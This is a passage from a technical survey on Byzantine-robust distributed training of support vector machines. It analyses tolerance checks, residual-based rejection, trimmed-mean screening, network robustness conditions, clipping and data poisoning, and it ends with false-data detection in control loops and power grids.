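Sometimes only one of two honest nodes rejects the other's vector. Suppose their vectors have lengths 1 and 0.905, and $\tau=0.1$. The node with the longer vector uses the one it receives, which is 9.5% shorter than its own, but the other node ignores the one it receives, which is 10.5% longer than its own. Only the first node updates its multiplier for this link, so the multipliers no longer sum to zero. The same thing happens when an attacker blocks messages in one direction. Neighbours could avoid this by using a link only when both accept it.

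### Staying within the tolerance

An attacker who knows $\tau$ can send false parameters that pass the test in every round. Suppose nodes A and B have converged to the correct classifier, $w=1$ and $b=0$, and use $\tau=0.1$. A Sybil node attaches to node A and always returns A's parameters with 0.09 added to the intercept. The two vectors differ in length by at most 0.09, so the message passes as long as A's vector is longer than 0.9. By the training formulas with $\eta=1$ and $VC_l=2$, the length of A's vector never falls below about 0.94.

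The error accumulates in node A's multiplier. After about 21 rounds, the two samples can no longer balance it and the intercept begins to rise. By about round 33, both nodes label node B's healthy sample as faulty. A smaller tolerance only delays this. With $\tau=0.001$, the attacker could add 0.0009 per round, and the samples would balance the error for about 2,200 rounds.

The test also allows much larger errors, because it compares only the lengths of the vectors. If the Sybil node returns $-r_A$, which assigns the opposite label to every reading, the lengths are equal and the message passes for every positive $\tau$. Node A's multiplier then changes by $\eta r_A in every round, so the parameters can stop changing only when they are all zero.

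Verification protects a node against a neighbour whose parameters are much larger or smaller than the node's own, as may happen after a crude attack or a hardware fault.

### Stricter comparisons

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, compare the whole vectors and reduce the tolerance during training. Their method, BALANCE, accepts a neighbour's parameters in round $t$ of $T$ if

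$$\|r_v-r_u\|\le\gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|r_v\| .$$

With the paper's values, $\gamma=0.3$ and $\kappa=1$, the tolerance falls from 30% to 11%. This gives honest nodes time to approach one another and excludes the reversed classifier, whose distance from $r_v$ is $2\|r_v\|$. The error of 0.09 in the previous example would still pass. But BALANCE has no multipliers. Each node trains locally and then mixes its parameters with the average of those it has accepted, so a constant error has the same influence in every round instead of accumulating.

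Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE more thoroughly than Zhang and Zhu tested their method. The default network had 20 nodes, four of them malicious, and each node had ten neighbours. The attacks included one by an opponent who knew the rule and all the honest nodes' parameters. In some of the data sets, about 80% of a node's images belonged to a single class. BALANCE outperformed eight other methods in these tests.

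Their proofs are less general. Both theorems assume that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, that these nodes stay connected when the malicious ones are removed, and that the loss is smooth, which excludes the hinge loss. The first theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly curved, and it bounds how far the final loss lies above its minimum. The second does not need strong curvature, but it bounds only the average squared gradient. Both bounds include a term proportional to $\gamma$ that does not shrink with more training. The first theorem holds for $\gamma$ up to a certain maximum. At that maximum, this term alone is at least 16 times the largest excess loss that an honest node could have under the paper's other assumptions, so the bound is informative only for a much smaller $\gamma$.

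A node can also keep a running total of its disagreements with each neighbour. In ROAD, a version of ADMM by Li and colleagues, each node adds up the distances $\|r_v-r_u\|$ over all rounds and labels a neighbour unreliable when the total exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues derive the threshold from an upper limit on the total between honest nodes. The total is useful here because a false neighbour can push the multipliers by at most $\eta$ times the total. A small constant error eventually crosses any threshold, though possibly after it has done damage. In the example, the samples can resist a total of about 2. Any error already in the multipliers also remains after the node excludes the neighbour, unless all nodes reset their multipliers.

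Choosing the limit is difficult in each of these methods. The threshold in ROAD depends on the eigenvalues of matrices that describe the whole network, which a single node may not know. Zhang and Zhu compare values of $\tau$ by the resulting risk, which a learner can do only with clean test data and a known attack. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) points out that computing the right limit for an earlier defence, which limits each neighbour's influence, would require knowing who the attackers are.

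### Rejecting sudden changes

In the rejection method, a node checks how much its own state has changed. Let $m_{vu}=\tfrac12(r_v+r_u)$ be the midpoint between the parameters of two neighbours. After each exchange, node $v$ computes the combined residual

$$J_v^{(t+1)}=\eta\sum_{u\in\mathcal B_v}\big\|m_{vu}^{(t+1)}-m_{vu}^{(t)}\big\|^2+\frac2\eta\,\big\|\alpha_v^{(t+1)}-\alpha_v^{(t)}\big\|^2 .$$

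The first term measures how far the midpoints have moved. The second measures the change in the multiplier, which is large when the node disagrees with its neighbours. The node keeps the update if

$$J_v^{(t+1)}\le\rho\,J_v^{(t)} .$$

If an update fails the check, the node restores its parameters, multiplier and residual from the previous round. The initial residual is high enough that the first update always passes.

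Zhang and Zhu tested three values of $\rho$ on the Spambase e-mails, again using four nodes with 60 samples each. The attacker targeted one node with a budget of $10^5$, beginning either at the start or after 60 rounds.

| $\rho$ | With an attack | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower risk than without the defence | Training slows down |
| 1.5 | Lower risk than without the defence | No effect |
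| 100 | Higher risk than without the defence | Not described |

They explain the poor result for $\rho=100$ by saying that wrong updates pass the test and accumulate. But if every update passed, the result would be the same as without the defence. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, the nodes must have rejected some updates, and these rejections must have made the result worse.

One possible reason is that a node sends its new parameters before it knows whether it will reject them, because it needs its neighbours' new parameters to compute the residual. If it then restores its old multiplier while its neighbours keep their new ones, the multipliers no longer sum to zero. One unnecessary rejection can therefore leave a lasting error even without an attack.

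### What the proof establishes

In ordinary training, the sum of the residuals over all nodes never increases, but an honest node can still fail the test in some rounds. If the total is 1 and one node's residual is 0.001, that residual can jump to 0.5 while the total falls. Zhang and Zhu argue from the non-increasing sum that every node passes the test for any $\rho>1$, because a failing node's residual would grow like $\rho^t$ and eventually exceed the total. This growth occurs only if the node fails in every round, so the argument proves only that a node cannot fail in every round forever.

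A line of five nodes is an example that works for every $\rho$. Only the two end nodes have samples, and all parameters start at zero. In the first round, only the end nodes' parameters change, so the middle node's residual is zero. In the second, its neighbours' parameters move towards those of the end nodes, and its residual becomes positive. Any positive number exceeds $\rho\times0$, so the middle node rejects the update, restores a residual of zero and rejects every later change. It therefore sends zeros in every round. Its neighbours cannot tell it from a captured node that always sends the same message, and such a node can draw the whole network to its own parameters.

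Zhang and Zhu use random starting values, so exact zeros are unlikely. A similar problem can still arise late in training, when all residuals are small. If a node then receives genuine new samples, its parameters move and the residual may rise by a large factor. Zhang and Zhu suggest combining all their defences, but adding samples after 50 rounds could cause a node to fail the rejection test.

The method is most useful against an attack that begins suddenly after the network has learned a good classifier. The nodes then keep that classifier but stop learning, which Zhang and Zhu describe as ending the training to prevent further damage. A gradual attack is harder to stop. With $\rho=1.5$, a node's residual can grow by a factor of 57 in ten rounds without failing the test, and a constant error in a neighbour's messages can produce a constant residual, which always passes.

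### Data poisoned before training

If an attacker alters the records once, before the first round, the network trains normally on the wrong data. The total residual still never increases, because the theorem behind the test holds for any data. The table shows this for the two-node example with $\eta=1$. It gives the residual, which is the same at both nodes, when node A has its true reading of 1 and when an attacker has changed it to 3.

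| Round | True reading | Poisoned reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.452 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.016 |

Both nodes accept every update, even with $\rho=1$, and the poisoned run has the smaller residual throughout. Training ends with $w=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, so the boundary passes through 1, node A's true reading. In the experiments, by contrast, the attacker recalculated the attack in every round, which can cause large jumps in the parameters that the test can detect.

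Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, also note that the rejection method assumes clean initial data, and they examine the samples instead. For each sample, they estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how the data are arranged around it, which tends to differ between genuine and altered samples. They give the sample a weight $\beta_n$ based on how much more likely that estimate is for a genuine sample than for an altered one. In the SVM, the weight multiplies the upper bound on the sample's influence, so a suspicious sample can move the boundary only a little.

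In their experiments, this reduced the classification error by 10% on average, against altered readings and flipped labels. Their distributed version uses a fusion centre that passes support vectors between nodes, so it does not keep the data private. A node in a consensus network could apply the same weights by replacing the bound $VC_l$ with $VC_l\beta_n$. The node would need estimates of what genuine and altered samples look like, and it could give a low weight to an unusual but genuine fault.

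## Discarding extreme messages

An attacker who knows a node's tolerance can keep false parameters just inside it. Screening needs no fixed tolerance, because each node ranks the values it receives and discards the most extreme ones before using the rest. The designer chooses $F$, the largest number of Byzantine nodes that the training should withstand. These nodes may know all the data and act together.

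### A trimmed mean of five numbers

Suppose a node receives the intercepts −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 50. Their mean is 10.04, so the one false value determines the result. The trimmed mean with $F=1$ drops the largest and smallest values and averages the other three, which gives 0.1. If the attacker sends −50 instead, the node drops −50 and 0.2 and gets 0. The honest values have a mean of 0.05, and no single false value can move the trimmed mean outside the range from 0 to 0.1.

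If at most $F$ of the values are false, every surviving value lies between the smallest and largest honest values. If a surviving false value were larger than all the honest ones, the $F$ discarded values above it would also have to be false, so there would be $F+1$ false values. The guarantee fails if $F$ is too small. With two false values of 50 and honest values of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, a node that uses $F=1$ keeps one of the false values and obtains 16.7.

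The median gives similar protection. *Giskard* (2026), a scheme for decentralised learning that also keeps the nodes' values private, uses a median of $n$ values. The paper proves that, for any $F$ below $n/2$ and apart from rounding, the result lies between two honest values. When the honest values are sorted in increasing order, these two are at positions $\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1-F$ and $\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1$. In the example they are the second and third, 0 and 0.1, the same range as for the trimmed mean.

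### Training with screened messages

Su and Vaidya added this kind of screening to distributed training in 2015, but only for problems with a single parameter. Yang and Bajwa published a version for distributed SVMs in 2016. It had no theoretical guarantee, as they acknowledge in *ByRDiE* (2017), which presents its successor. ByRDiE trains one parameter at a time, which turns training into a series of single-parameter problems. For parameter $k$, each round has three steps.

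1. Each node broadcasts its current value $r_{v,k}$.
2. Each node sorts the values from its neighbours and discards the $F$ largest and the $F$ smallest. The set $\mathcal K_v$ contains the neighbours whose values remain.
3. Each node averages the remaining values with its own and takes a step that lowers its local loss $f_v$:

$$r_{v,k}\;\leftarrow\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal B_v|-2F+1}\Big(r_{v,k}+\sum_{u\in\mathcal K_v}r_{u,k}\Big)-s_t\,\frac{\partial f_v}{\partial r_k}.$$

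The step size $s_t$ shrinks over time, for example in proportion to $1/t$. After $T$ rounds, the nodes move on to the next parameter, and they go through all the parameters repeatedly.

For images with 784 pixels, ByRDiE needs at least 784 rounds to update every weight once. *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019) removed this bottleneck by screening and updating all parameters in every round. A node may then use one neighbour's first weight and discard the same neighbour's second.

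Neither method has multipliers, so a small constant error does not accumulate as it does in unprotected ADMM. A captured node that always sends the same parameters can't take over the network either. Once the honest nodes' parameters are closer to one another than to the false ones, the false ones are the most extreme, and every node discards them.

Screening is harder to add to ADMM, because a node may discard a neighbour's value while the neighbour keeps the node's, which unbalances their multipliers. The survey *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) mentions an ADMM variant for signal detection that uses a trimmed mean but has no guarantee. *ZOAR-ADMM* (Cao and Lai, 2021) instead has each node filter its neighbours by how far their parameters have been from its own in the past, much as ROAD does.

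The loss also has to be smooth, so Yang and Bajwa replace the hinge loss with its square, $\max\{0,1-y(w^Tx+b)\}^2$, which has no kink. *Adversarial-resilient Machine Learning for the Internet-of-Things* (Yang and Bajwa, 2021) still lists losses with kinks and methods with multipliers as open problems, and the procedure that Zhang and Zhu attacked has both.

### Tests on handwritten digits

The clearest results come from the BRIDGE paper. Yang and Bajwa split the 60,000 MNIST training images among 100 nodes and linked each pair of nodes with a probability of one half. Ten nodes were Byzantine and broadcast random vectors. The nodes trained linear classifiers with the squared hinge loss to recognise all ten digits, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

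| Training method | Byzantine nodes | Accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging without screening | 0 | 89.8 |
| Averaging without screening | 10 | 10.3 |
| ByRDiE | 10 | 89.2 |
| BRIDGE | 10 | 89.3 |
| Each node alone | none involved | 84.3 |

Screening thus recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack, and the honest nodes did better together than alone. Far fewer attackers would have been enough to ruin the unprotected training. Yang and Bajwa report another test in which a single Byzantine node among 100 reduced the accuracy to 9.8%. They also list a distributed ADMM that reached only 10% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 when ten of 100 nodes were Byzantine.

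Cooperation matters more when each node has less data. In the ByRDiE paper, 50 nodes learned to tell the digits 5 and 8 apart from only 10 to 30 images each, while ten of them broadcast random numbers between 0 and 1. ByRDiE was more accurate than nodes training alone, and averaging without screening failed. Accuracy rose fastest with $T=1$, but the nodes' classifiers differed most in the early rounds, whereas with $T=4$ they stayed similar and improved more slowly.

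Screening discards some neighbours' messages, so each node needs enough neighbours, which limited ByRDiE in small networks. With 20 nodes and ten images each, accuracy fell and the nodes agreed less closely as the number of attackers rose from one to four. With five or more attackers, ByRDiE was often unusable because some nodes had fewer than $2F+1$ neighbours.

Yang and colleagues also tested other screening rules in BRIDGE, in a network of 20 nodes with two attackers. Krum, which selects the whole vector that lies closest to the vectors nearest it, did worst. Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimming step, did well, but each node needed at least $4F+1$ neighbours. All of these attackers sent random numbers, which are easier to screen out than values chosen to do damage.

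### How many links screening needs

A node that discards $2F$ messages in every round may discard everything from a distant part of the network. LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a measure for this, $r$-robustness, in 2013. *A "Safe Kernel" Approach for Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus* (2019) defines a network as $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of nodes that do not overlap, at least one group contains a node with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group.

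If a network is $(2F+1)$-robust, then for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside that group. This node discards at most $2F$ values, so it keeps at least one from outside its group. Two groups of honest nodes therefore cannot both ignore everyone else and settle on different classifiers.

In a fully linked network of six nodes, the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most three members, so each of them has at least three neighbours outside the group. The network is therefore 3-robust and tolerates one Byzantine node. To tolerate two, it would have to be 5-robust, but when the network is split into two groups of three, each node has only three neighbours outside its group.

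A ring of six nodes tolerates no compromised nodes. If two separate groups each consist of two adjacent nodes, every node in them has only one neighbour outside its group, so the ring is only 1-robust. With $F=1$, a node in the ring would discard the messages from both its neighbours and train alone. In a star, any two outer nodes can be treated as groups of one, and each has only the centre as a neighbour, so the star is also only 1-robust. An outer node receives one message, fewer than the two it could discard. *Resilient Consensus Through Event-based Communication* (2018) notes that a network is 1-robust exactly when it has a directed spanning tree, meaning that some node can reach all the others. If links are two-way, this means that the network is connected.

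Yang and Bajwa use a different condition. They remove the Byzantine nodes and then up to $F$ more incoming links at each honest node. Whichever links they remove, a group of at least $F+1$ nodes must still have paths to all the others. The next table applies both conditions to six nodes.

| Network of six nodes | Links | Largest $r$ | $F$ by $(2F+1)$-robustness | $F$ by Yang and Bajwa's condition |
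|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully linked | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Each node linked to all but one | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ring | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Star | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that $(2F+1)$-robustness is sufficient but not always necessary. The two conditions also require different numbers of nodes in a fully linked network. According to *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks* (2017), a fully linked network of $n$ nodes is $r$-robust for $r$ up to $n/2$, rounded up. $(2F+1)$-robustness therefore requires five nodes to tolerate one attacker and nine to tolerate two. Yang and Bajwa's condition requires only four and seven, or $3F+1$ in general. Byzantine nodes are named after a problem with the same threshold, in which generals have to agree on whether to attack although some of them are traitors. More than two thirds of the generals have to be loyal.

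Zhang and Zhu recommend networks with many links, few nodes and a balanced layout. Only the first recommendation applies to screening. The fully linked three-node networks in many of their experiments are too small for screening to tolerate even one attacker, and a ring can't tolerate one either, although it is perfectly balanced.

A network with many links can still fail to reach agreement if the links are in the wrong places. Suppose two fully linked groups of ten nodes are joined by ten links, so that each node has one link to the other group. Every node has ten neighbours, and someone would have to remove ten nodes to split the network. But each node has only one neighbour in the other group, so the network is only 1-robust. If one group starts with an intercept of 0 and the other with 1, each node with $F=1$ discards the single value from the other group. Without new information from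 the data, the groups will never agree, even if there is no attacker.

Checking these conditions is difficult for a large network, and Yang and Bajwa know of no efficient way to check theirs. They found that their condition often holds in networks with random links if every node has more than $2F$ neighbours.

### A compromise among honest nodes

Screened training does not generally lead to the pooled SVM, even for the honest nodes' data. For one parameter, Yang and Bajwa show that the honest nodes agree on the minimum of a weighted sum

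$$\sum_{v\ \text{honest}}a_v f_v,\qquad a_v\ge0,\quad \sum_v a_v=1 .$$

The pooled problem would give every node the same weight. With screening, the weights depend on which values the nodes discard, so an attacker can influence the weights even if the nodes discard all of its false values.

Suppose a fully linked network has five honest nodes and one Byzantine node, with $F=1$. Each honest node $v$ has the loss $\tfrac12(b-b_v)^2$, where $b_v$ is the intercept that best fits its data. This intercept is 0 for three of the honest nodes and 1 for the other two, so the pooled solution for the honest nodes is 0.4. If the Byzantine node always sends an enormous positive value, every honest node discards it, along with one of the low honest values. The averages then give the two groups equal weight, and training leads to 0.5. If the Byzantine node always sends an enormous negative value, the honest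 nodes discard it and one of the high honest values instead. The two nodes with $b_v=1$ then have a combined weight of one quarter, and training leads to 0.25.

No method can avoid this entirely. Suppose five nodes send parameters that fit one classifier and the sixth sends parameters that fit unusual data. The sixth node may be honest, in which case its data should count, or it may be an attacker that invented the data, which should then be ignored. The other five nodes receive the same messages in both cases, so they reach the same result. That result can be right in both cases only if the sixth node's data make no difference to the solution.

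The same argument applies to every group of $F$ nodes. Recovering the honest nodes' pooled solution exactly requires data redundant enough that leaving out any $F$ nodes does not change the solution.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

If all the honest nodes draw their samples from the same source, the weights matter much less. Every local loss $f_v$ then estimates the same expected loss on new data, and so does any weighted average of them. This is how Yang and Bajwa obtain a guarantee for ByRDiE. They assume that

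- at most $F$ nodes are Byzantine and the network meets their condition on the links,
- all honest samples are independent and come from the same distribution,
- the loss is convex, bounded and smooth, and the penalty on large weights is smooth and strictly convex.

The honest nodes then end up with the same classifier. Let $H$ be their number, $N$ the number of samples at each and $P$ the number of parameters. In the version with many rounds per parameter, the probability that the final expected loss exceeds its minimum by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

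$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{4HN\epsilon^2}{c_1^2H\bar a^2+\epsilon^2}+H\log\frac{c_2}{\epsilon}+P\log\frac{c_3}{\epsilon}\Big).$$

The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on the problem. The quantity $\bar a^2$ is the largest sum of squared weights $\sum_v a_v^2$ that occurs during training. It equals $1/H$ if all honest nodes have equal weight and 1 if a single node determines the result. As $N$ grows, the first term outweighs the other two and the probability falls to zero. The theorem for BRIDGE is similar but assumes a strongly convex loss.

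The expression $N/\bar a^2$ acts as the effective number of samples. For 40 honest nodes with 30 samples each, it ranges from 30, as if every node trained alone, to 1,200, as if the honest nodes had pooled their data. An attacker who makes the weights more uneven lowers this number and so reduces the benefit of cooperation.

The bound is far too loose to tell an operator how many samples to collect. Yang and Bajwa's formulas require more than a trillion samples per node before the bound falls below 1, assuming 784 parameters, 40 equally weighted honest nodes, $\epsilon=0.1$, and a value of 1 for the loss bound, the smoothness constants and the range of the parameters. Their experiments used a few dozen. The theorem establishes that more data lead to the right classifier, but the evidence that the method works with realistic amounts of data comes from the simulations.

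### A fault that only one node observes

Data from sensors in a plant rarely meet the assumption of a common distribution, because the sensors monitor different machines. Suppose six fully linked nodes measure vibration and temperature, both relative to a reference level. At nodes 1 to 5, the sample from a healthy motor is $(-1,0)$ and the sample from a faulty one is $(1,0)$. Only node 6 has observed a fault that appears in the temperature. Its healthy sample is $(0,-1)$ and its faulty sample is $(0,1)$. All the nodes are honest, but the operator has set $F=1$ as a precaution.

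Let each node's loss be the mean squared hinge loss plus $0.05\|w\|^2$. The intercept is zero throughout by symmetry. The pooled classifier minimises

$$\tfrac56(1-w_1)^2+\tfrac16(1-w_2)^2+0.05\,(w_1^2+w_2^2),$$

which gives $w_1=0.943$ and $w_2=0.769$. It recognises both faults.

With screening, all weights start at zero. The data at nodes 1 to 5 contain no information about temperature, so these nodes keep $w_2=0$. Node 6 raises its own $w_2$ and sends a positive value. Each of the others receives four zeros and this positive value, discards the positive value as the largest, and stays at zero. Node 6 receives only zeros, which pull its $w_2$ back down towards zero as the step size shrinks. The network ends up with $w_1=0.952$ and $w_2=0$, and both of node 6's samples get a score of zero.

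Node 6 would have found $w_2=0.952$ if it had trained alone, so screening has made it worse at recognising the fault that the other nodes could have learned about only from it. The other nodes cannot distinguish its honest messages from an attack on the temperature weight.

If node 5 has also observed the temperature fault, each of the other nodes receives two positive values and discards only one. Training then gives $w_2=0.833$, close to the pooled value of 0.870. But if an attacker captures one of the two nodes, only one honest observer is left and $w_2$ falls back to zero. Three nodes therefore have to observe the fault if one of them may be captured. For $F$ attackers, a well-connected network needs $2F+1$ observers, so that at least $F+1$ honest ones remain.

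The problem becomes worse when each of the six nodes has observed a different fault, and each fault shows up in a different measurement. For every weight, five nodes then send zero and one sends a positive value that the others discard. All six weights tend to zero and the network learns nothing, whereas the pooled classifier would have a weight of 0.769 for every measurement.

This happens because BRIDGE and ByRDiE screen each parameter separately. Rules that keep or reject whole vectors would not produce a combination that no node had sent, but would still reject vectors that differ from the rest. The error of most robust methods also grows with the number of dimensions, as Liu, Huang and colleagues point out in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*.

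An operator can create redundancy by having several sensors observe each machine or by copying data between nodes. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025) give the same training data to several devices, which send combined gradients to a server. Honest messages then resemble one another more closely, and false ones stand out. Copying data is not an option where the records have to stay private.

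### Poisoned data count as a Byzantine node

Yang and Bajwa define a node as Byzantine if it doesn't update its parameters by the intended rule or broadcasts something other than the result. A node with poisoned data runs the correct program, but its update differs from the one its true data would have produced. Its samples also no longer come from the common distribution the guarantee requires. The node therefore has to count towards $F$, even if the attacker has changed only one record.

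Screening therefore works well against heavy poisoning at a few nodes but poorly against light poisoning at many. Suppose six fully linked nodes hold 40 samples each. If the attacker flips all 40 labels at one node, 17% of the labels are wrong, but only one node is Byzantine and the guarantee still holds. If the attacker flips one label at each node, only 2.5% of the labels are wrong, but all six nodes count as Byzantine, so there are no honest nodes to which the guarantee could apply.

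The damage in the second case may well be small, because each node's loss is only slightly wrong and so is any compromise among them. But screening does not reduce this damage. If light poisoning raises the intercept at every node by 0.05, the trimmed mean also rises by 0.05.

Plain averaging can protect against poisoned labels better than screening does. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) analyses training with a central server. If the honest nodes' data differ enough, the plain mean achieves the best possible order of error, and the robust rules do not always beat it. A poisoned node can move the mean only as far as its data allow, while screening may discard honest nodes with unusual data. The bound for averaging under flipped labels, discussed earlier, suggests the same for networks without a server.

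Not all experiments agree. *Defense strategies in federated learning against adversarial attacks* tests label flipping on two sets of network traffic from connected devices and finds that the trimmed mean is the most robust of the defences it compares. This would fit the theory if the clients' data were fairly similar, because trimming would then discard little unique information. Neither result helps a designer who expects false messages as well as false labels, because a single false message can shift a plain mean by any amount.

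### Clipping and inconspicuous attacks

Clipping limits the influence of an unusual message instead of removing it. In ClippedGossip, a method by He and colleagues, each node measures every neighbour's parameters relative to its own and shortens the difference if it is too long:

$$r_v\;\leftarrow\;r_v+\sum_{u\in\mathcal B_v}a_{vu}\,(r_u-r_v)\,\min\!\Big\{1,\frac{\tau}{\|r_u-r_v\|}\Big\}.$$

A neighbour with the weight $a_{vu}=\tfrac16$ can then move the node by at most $\tau/6$ per round, whatever it sends. In the example with the temperature fault, a sufficiently large $\tau$ would let node 6's messages through unchanged, and with equal weights the network would find the pooled classifier. But clipping with the same $\tau$ would allow a Byzantine node as much influence as node 6, and it could push the other nodes in the opposite direction.

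The limit also has to shrink during training, because otherwise the attacker can push by $\tau/6$ in every round while the steps that the nodes take to fit their data get smaller. The rule that He and colleagues give for setting the limit requires knowing which nodes are attackers. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* describes a more practical rule by Gaucher and colleagues from 2025, in which each node first removes the neighbours whose parameters are furthest from its own, then clips the others with a limit that it can calculate. These methods still require a well-connected network, because the honest nodes have to remain connected without the attackers.

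The hardest messages to screen out are those that lie within the range of the honest ones. In an attack known as ALIE, short for "a little is enough", the Byzantine nodes all shift their parameters in the same direction, by an amount that is small compared with the normal differences between honest nodes. A trimmed mean may therefore keep the false values and discard honest ones at the other end of the range. The mean stays within the honest range in each round, but the attackers push it towards the same side every time.

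*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) tests GT-PD-L, a method that combines clipping with the random removal of links, on MNIST under three attacks. The attackers used ALIE, reversed the signs of their messages, or tried to turn the combined update away from the honest direction. GT-PD-L had the highest accuracy under all three and beat the trimmed mean by up to 4.3 percentage points under stealthy attacks. Its accuracy held up even when attackers evaded link removal, because clipping still limited their influence.

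GT-PD-L also keeps the averaging weights balanced, so each node has as much total influence on others as they have on it. A trimmed mean generally loses this balance, which is one reason it leads to a compromise with unequal weights. GT-PD-L's guarantee still depends on a limit on the total averaging weight of the Byzantine nodes.

### Screening at a central server

In a federated SVM, the nodes send their updates to a server, which combines them and returns a common classifier. The layout of the network then no longer matters for screening, because the server receives every message. According to Yang and colleagues, a trimmed mean at the server requires only $V\ge2F+1$ nodes, so three nodes are enough to tolerate one attacker. For smooth, strongly convex losses and data from a common source, the error is of the order

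$$\frac{F}{V\sqrt N}+\frac1{\sqrt{VN}} .$$

The first term is the error the attack adds, and the second is the usual sampling error for $VN$ samples. If a fixed share of the nodes is Byzantine, adding nodes reduces only the second term. With 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine, and 2,500 samples per node, the terms are 0.0040 and 0.0045, ignoring constant factors, so the attack roughly doubles the error.

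*Byzantine-robust distributed support vector machine* (2025) studies SVM training in which nodes may send arbitrary information to a central machine. It proves that its estimators converge and that, after a certain number of rounds, their statistical error is close to the best possible. Nodes in a network without a server cannot use this result directly, because each receives only its neighbours' messages.

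The data at the clients remain a weak point. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2023) applied two widely used poisoning attacks to federated SVMs in *Towards Poisoning of Federated Support Vector Machines with Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attackers control some of the clients and aim to lower the accuracy of the global classifier. A server that screens the updates can limit the effect of such clients if there are few of them and the others have similar data. However, the server is no better than a neighbour at telling a poisoned client from an honest one with a rare fault.

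## Classifiers that watch a control loop

When a controller acts on a classifier's label, a wrong label changes the physical process and therefore the classifier's next readings. Even a correct label can cause trouble. Suppose a controller uses the earlier vibration classifier, with its boundary at 1.5, to run a motor while the label is "healthy" and stop it when the label is "faulty". A faulty motor vibrates at 5, so the controller stops it. The reading then falls to 0, the label changes to "healthy", and the controller restarts the motor. This cycle repeats until somebody intervenes. The designer can prevent it by requiring a person to clear the alarm before a restart.

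The same loop can spoil the training data without any attacker. While the motor stands still, its node records readings of 0. If an inspector later marks all of that day's records as faulty, the node stores the same false samples it would have stored if an attacker had lowered the readings from 5 to 0. When the controller stops a motor early, the node also never records how a fault develops.

An attacker can use the controller to do physical damage. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe how an intruder took over valve controllers in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Australia, in January 2000. A million litres of sewage flooded a park, the grounds of a hotel and a river. If an alarm shuts down the plant, an attacker can cause an outage by deliberately setting off the detector.

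### Missed attacks, false alarms and delay

The risk used so far counts every error equally, which makes it a poor measure when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 98% of attacks and raises false alarms for 1% of normal readings, and it checks 100,000 sets of readings, 100 of which are falsified. The table compares it with a detector that never raises an alarm. The last column assigns a loss of 1 to each false alarm and 1,000 to each missed attack.

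| | Missed attacks | False alarms | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working detector | 2 | 999 | 1.00% | 2,999 |
| No alarms at all | 100 | 0 | 0.10% | 100,000 |

The useless detector has a tenth of the working detector's risk, but the working detector is better when errors are weighted by harm and a missed attack does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

In *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020) also warn that accuracy is meaningful only if the test data contain as many attacks as normal readings. They recommend looking at recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches, and precision, the share of alarms that are real. But precision depends on how common attacks are. In the example, only 9% of the alarms are real. If half of the readings were attacks, the same detector would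 have a precision of 99%. High precision on balanced test data is therefore a poor guide to how often operators will respond to false alarms.

A learner can include the costs in training by multiplying the hinge loss of every sample labelled "attack" by a factor $k$. In the distributed procedure, this raises the upper bound on such a sample's influence from $VC_l$ to $kVC_l$. It also helps an attacker who can flip labels, because a normal reading falsely labelled "attack" can then influence the boundary up to $k$ times as much as before.

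Operators can also reduce false alarms by waiting for a second alarm in a row before acting. If the detector in the example checked the readings once a minute, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day. Waiting for the second alarm would cut this to about one a week if the errors in successive minutes were independent. They often aren't, because an unusual but harmless load can last for hours.

This adds a delay of one minute, and how much that matters depends on the process. If a disturbance grows by 20% a minute and becomes dangerous once it has doubled, the controller has less than four minutes to respond. A slow process, such as heating a building, can tolerate a much longer delay. If nodes vote on a label before acting, exchanging messages adds further delay.

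### Readings that are false but consistent

Power grids have been the main test case for detectors of false readings. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid from meter readings. In a common simplified model, the state consists of the voltage angles at the buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. In this section, $x$ stands for the $n$ unknown state variables and $z$ for the $m$ readings. They are related by

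$$z=Hx+e,$$

where the matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines, and $e$ contains the measurement errors. With a diagonal matrix $W$ that gives more weight to more precise meters, the usual estimate is

$$\hat x=(H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz .$$

There are more meters than state variables, so the control centre can check whether the readings are consistent with each other. It computes the residual $z-H\hat x$, the difference between the actual readings and those that the estimated state would produce, and flags possible bad data if the residual's length exceeds a threshold.

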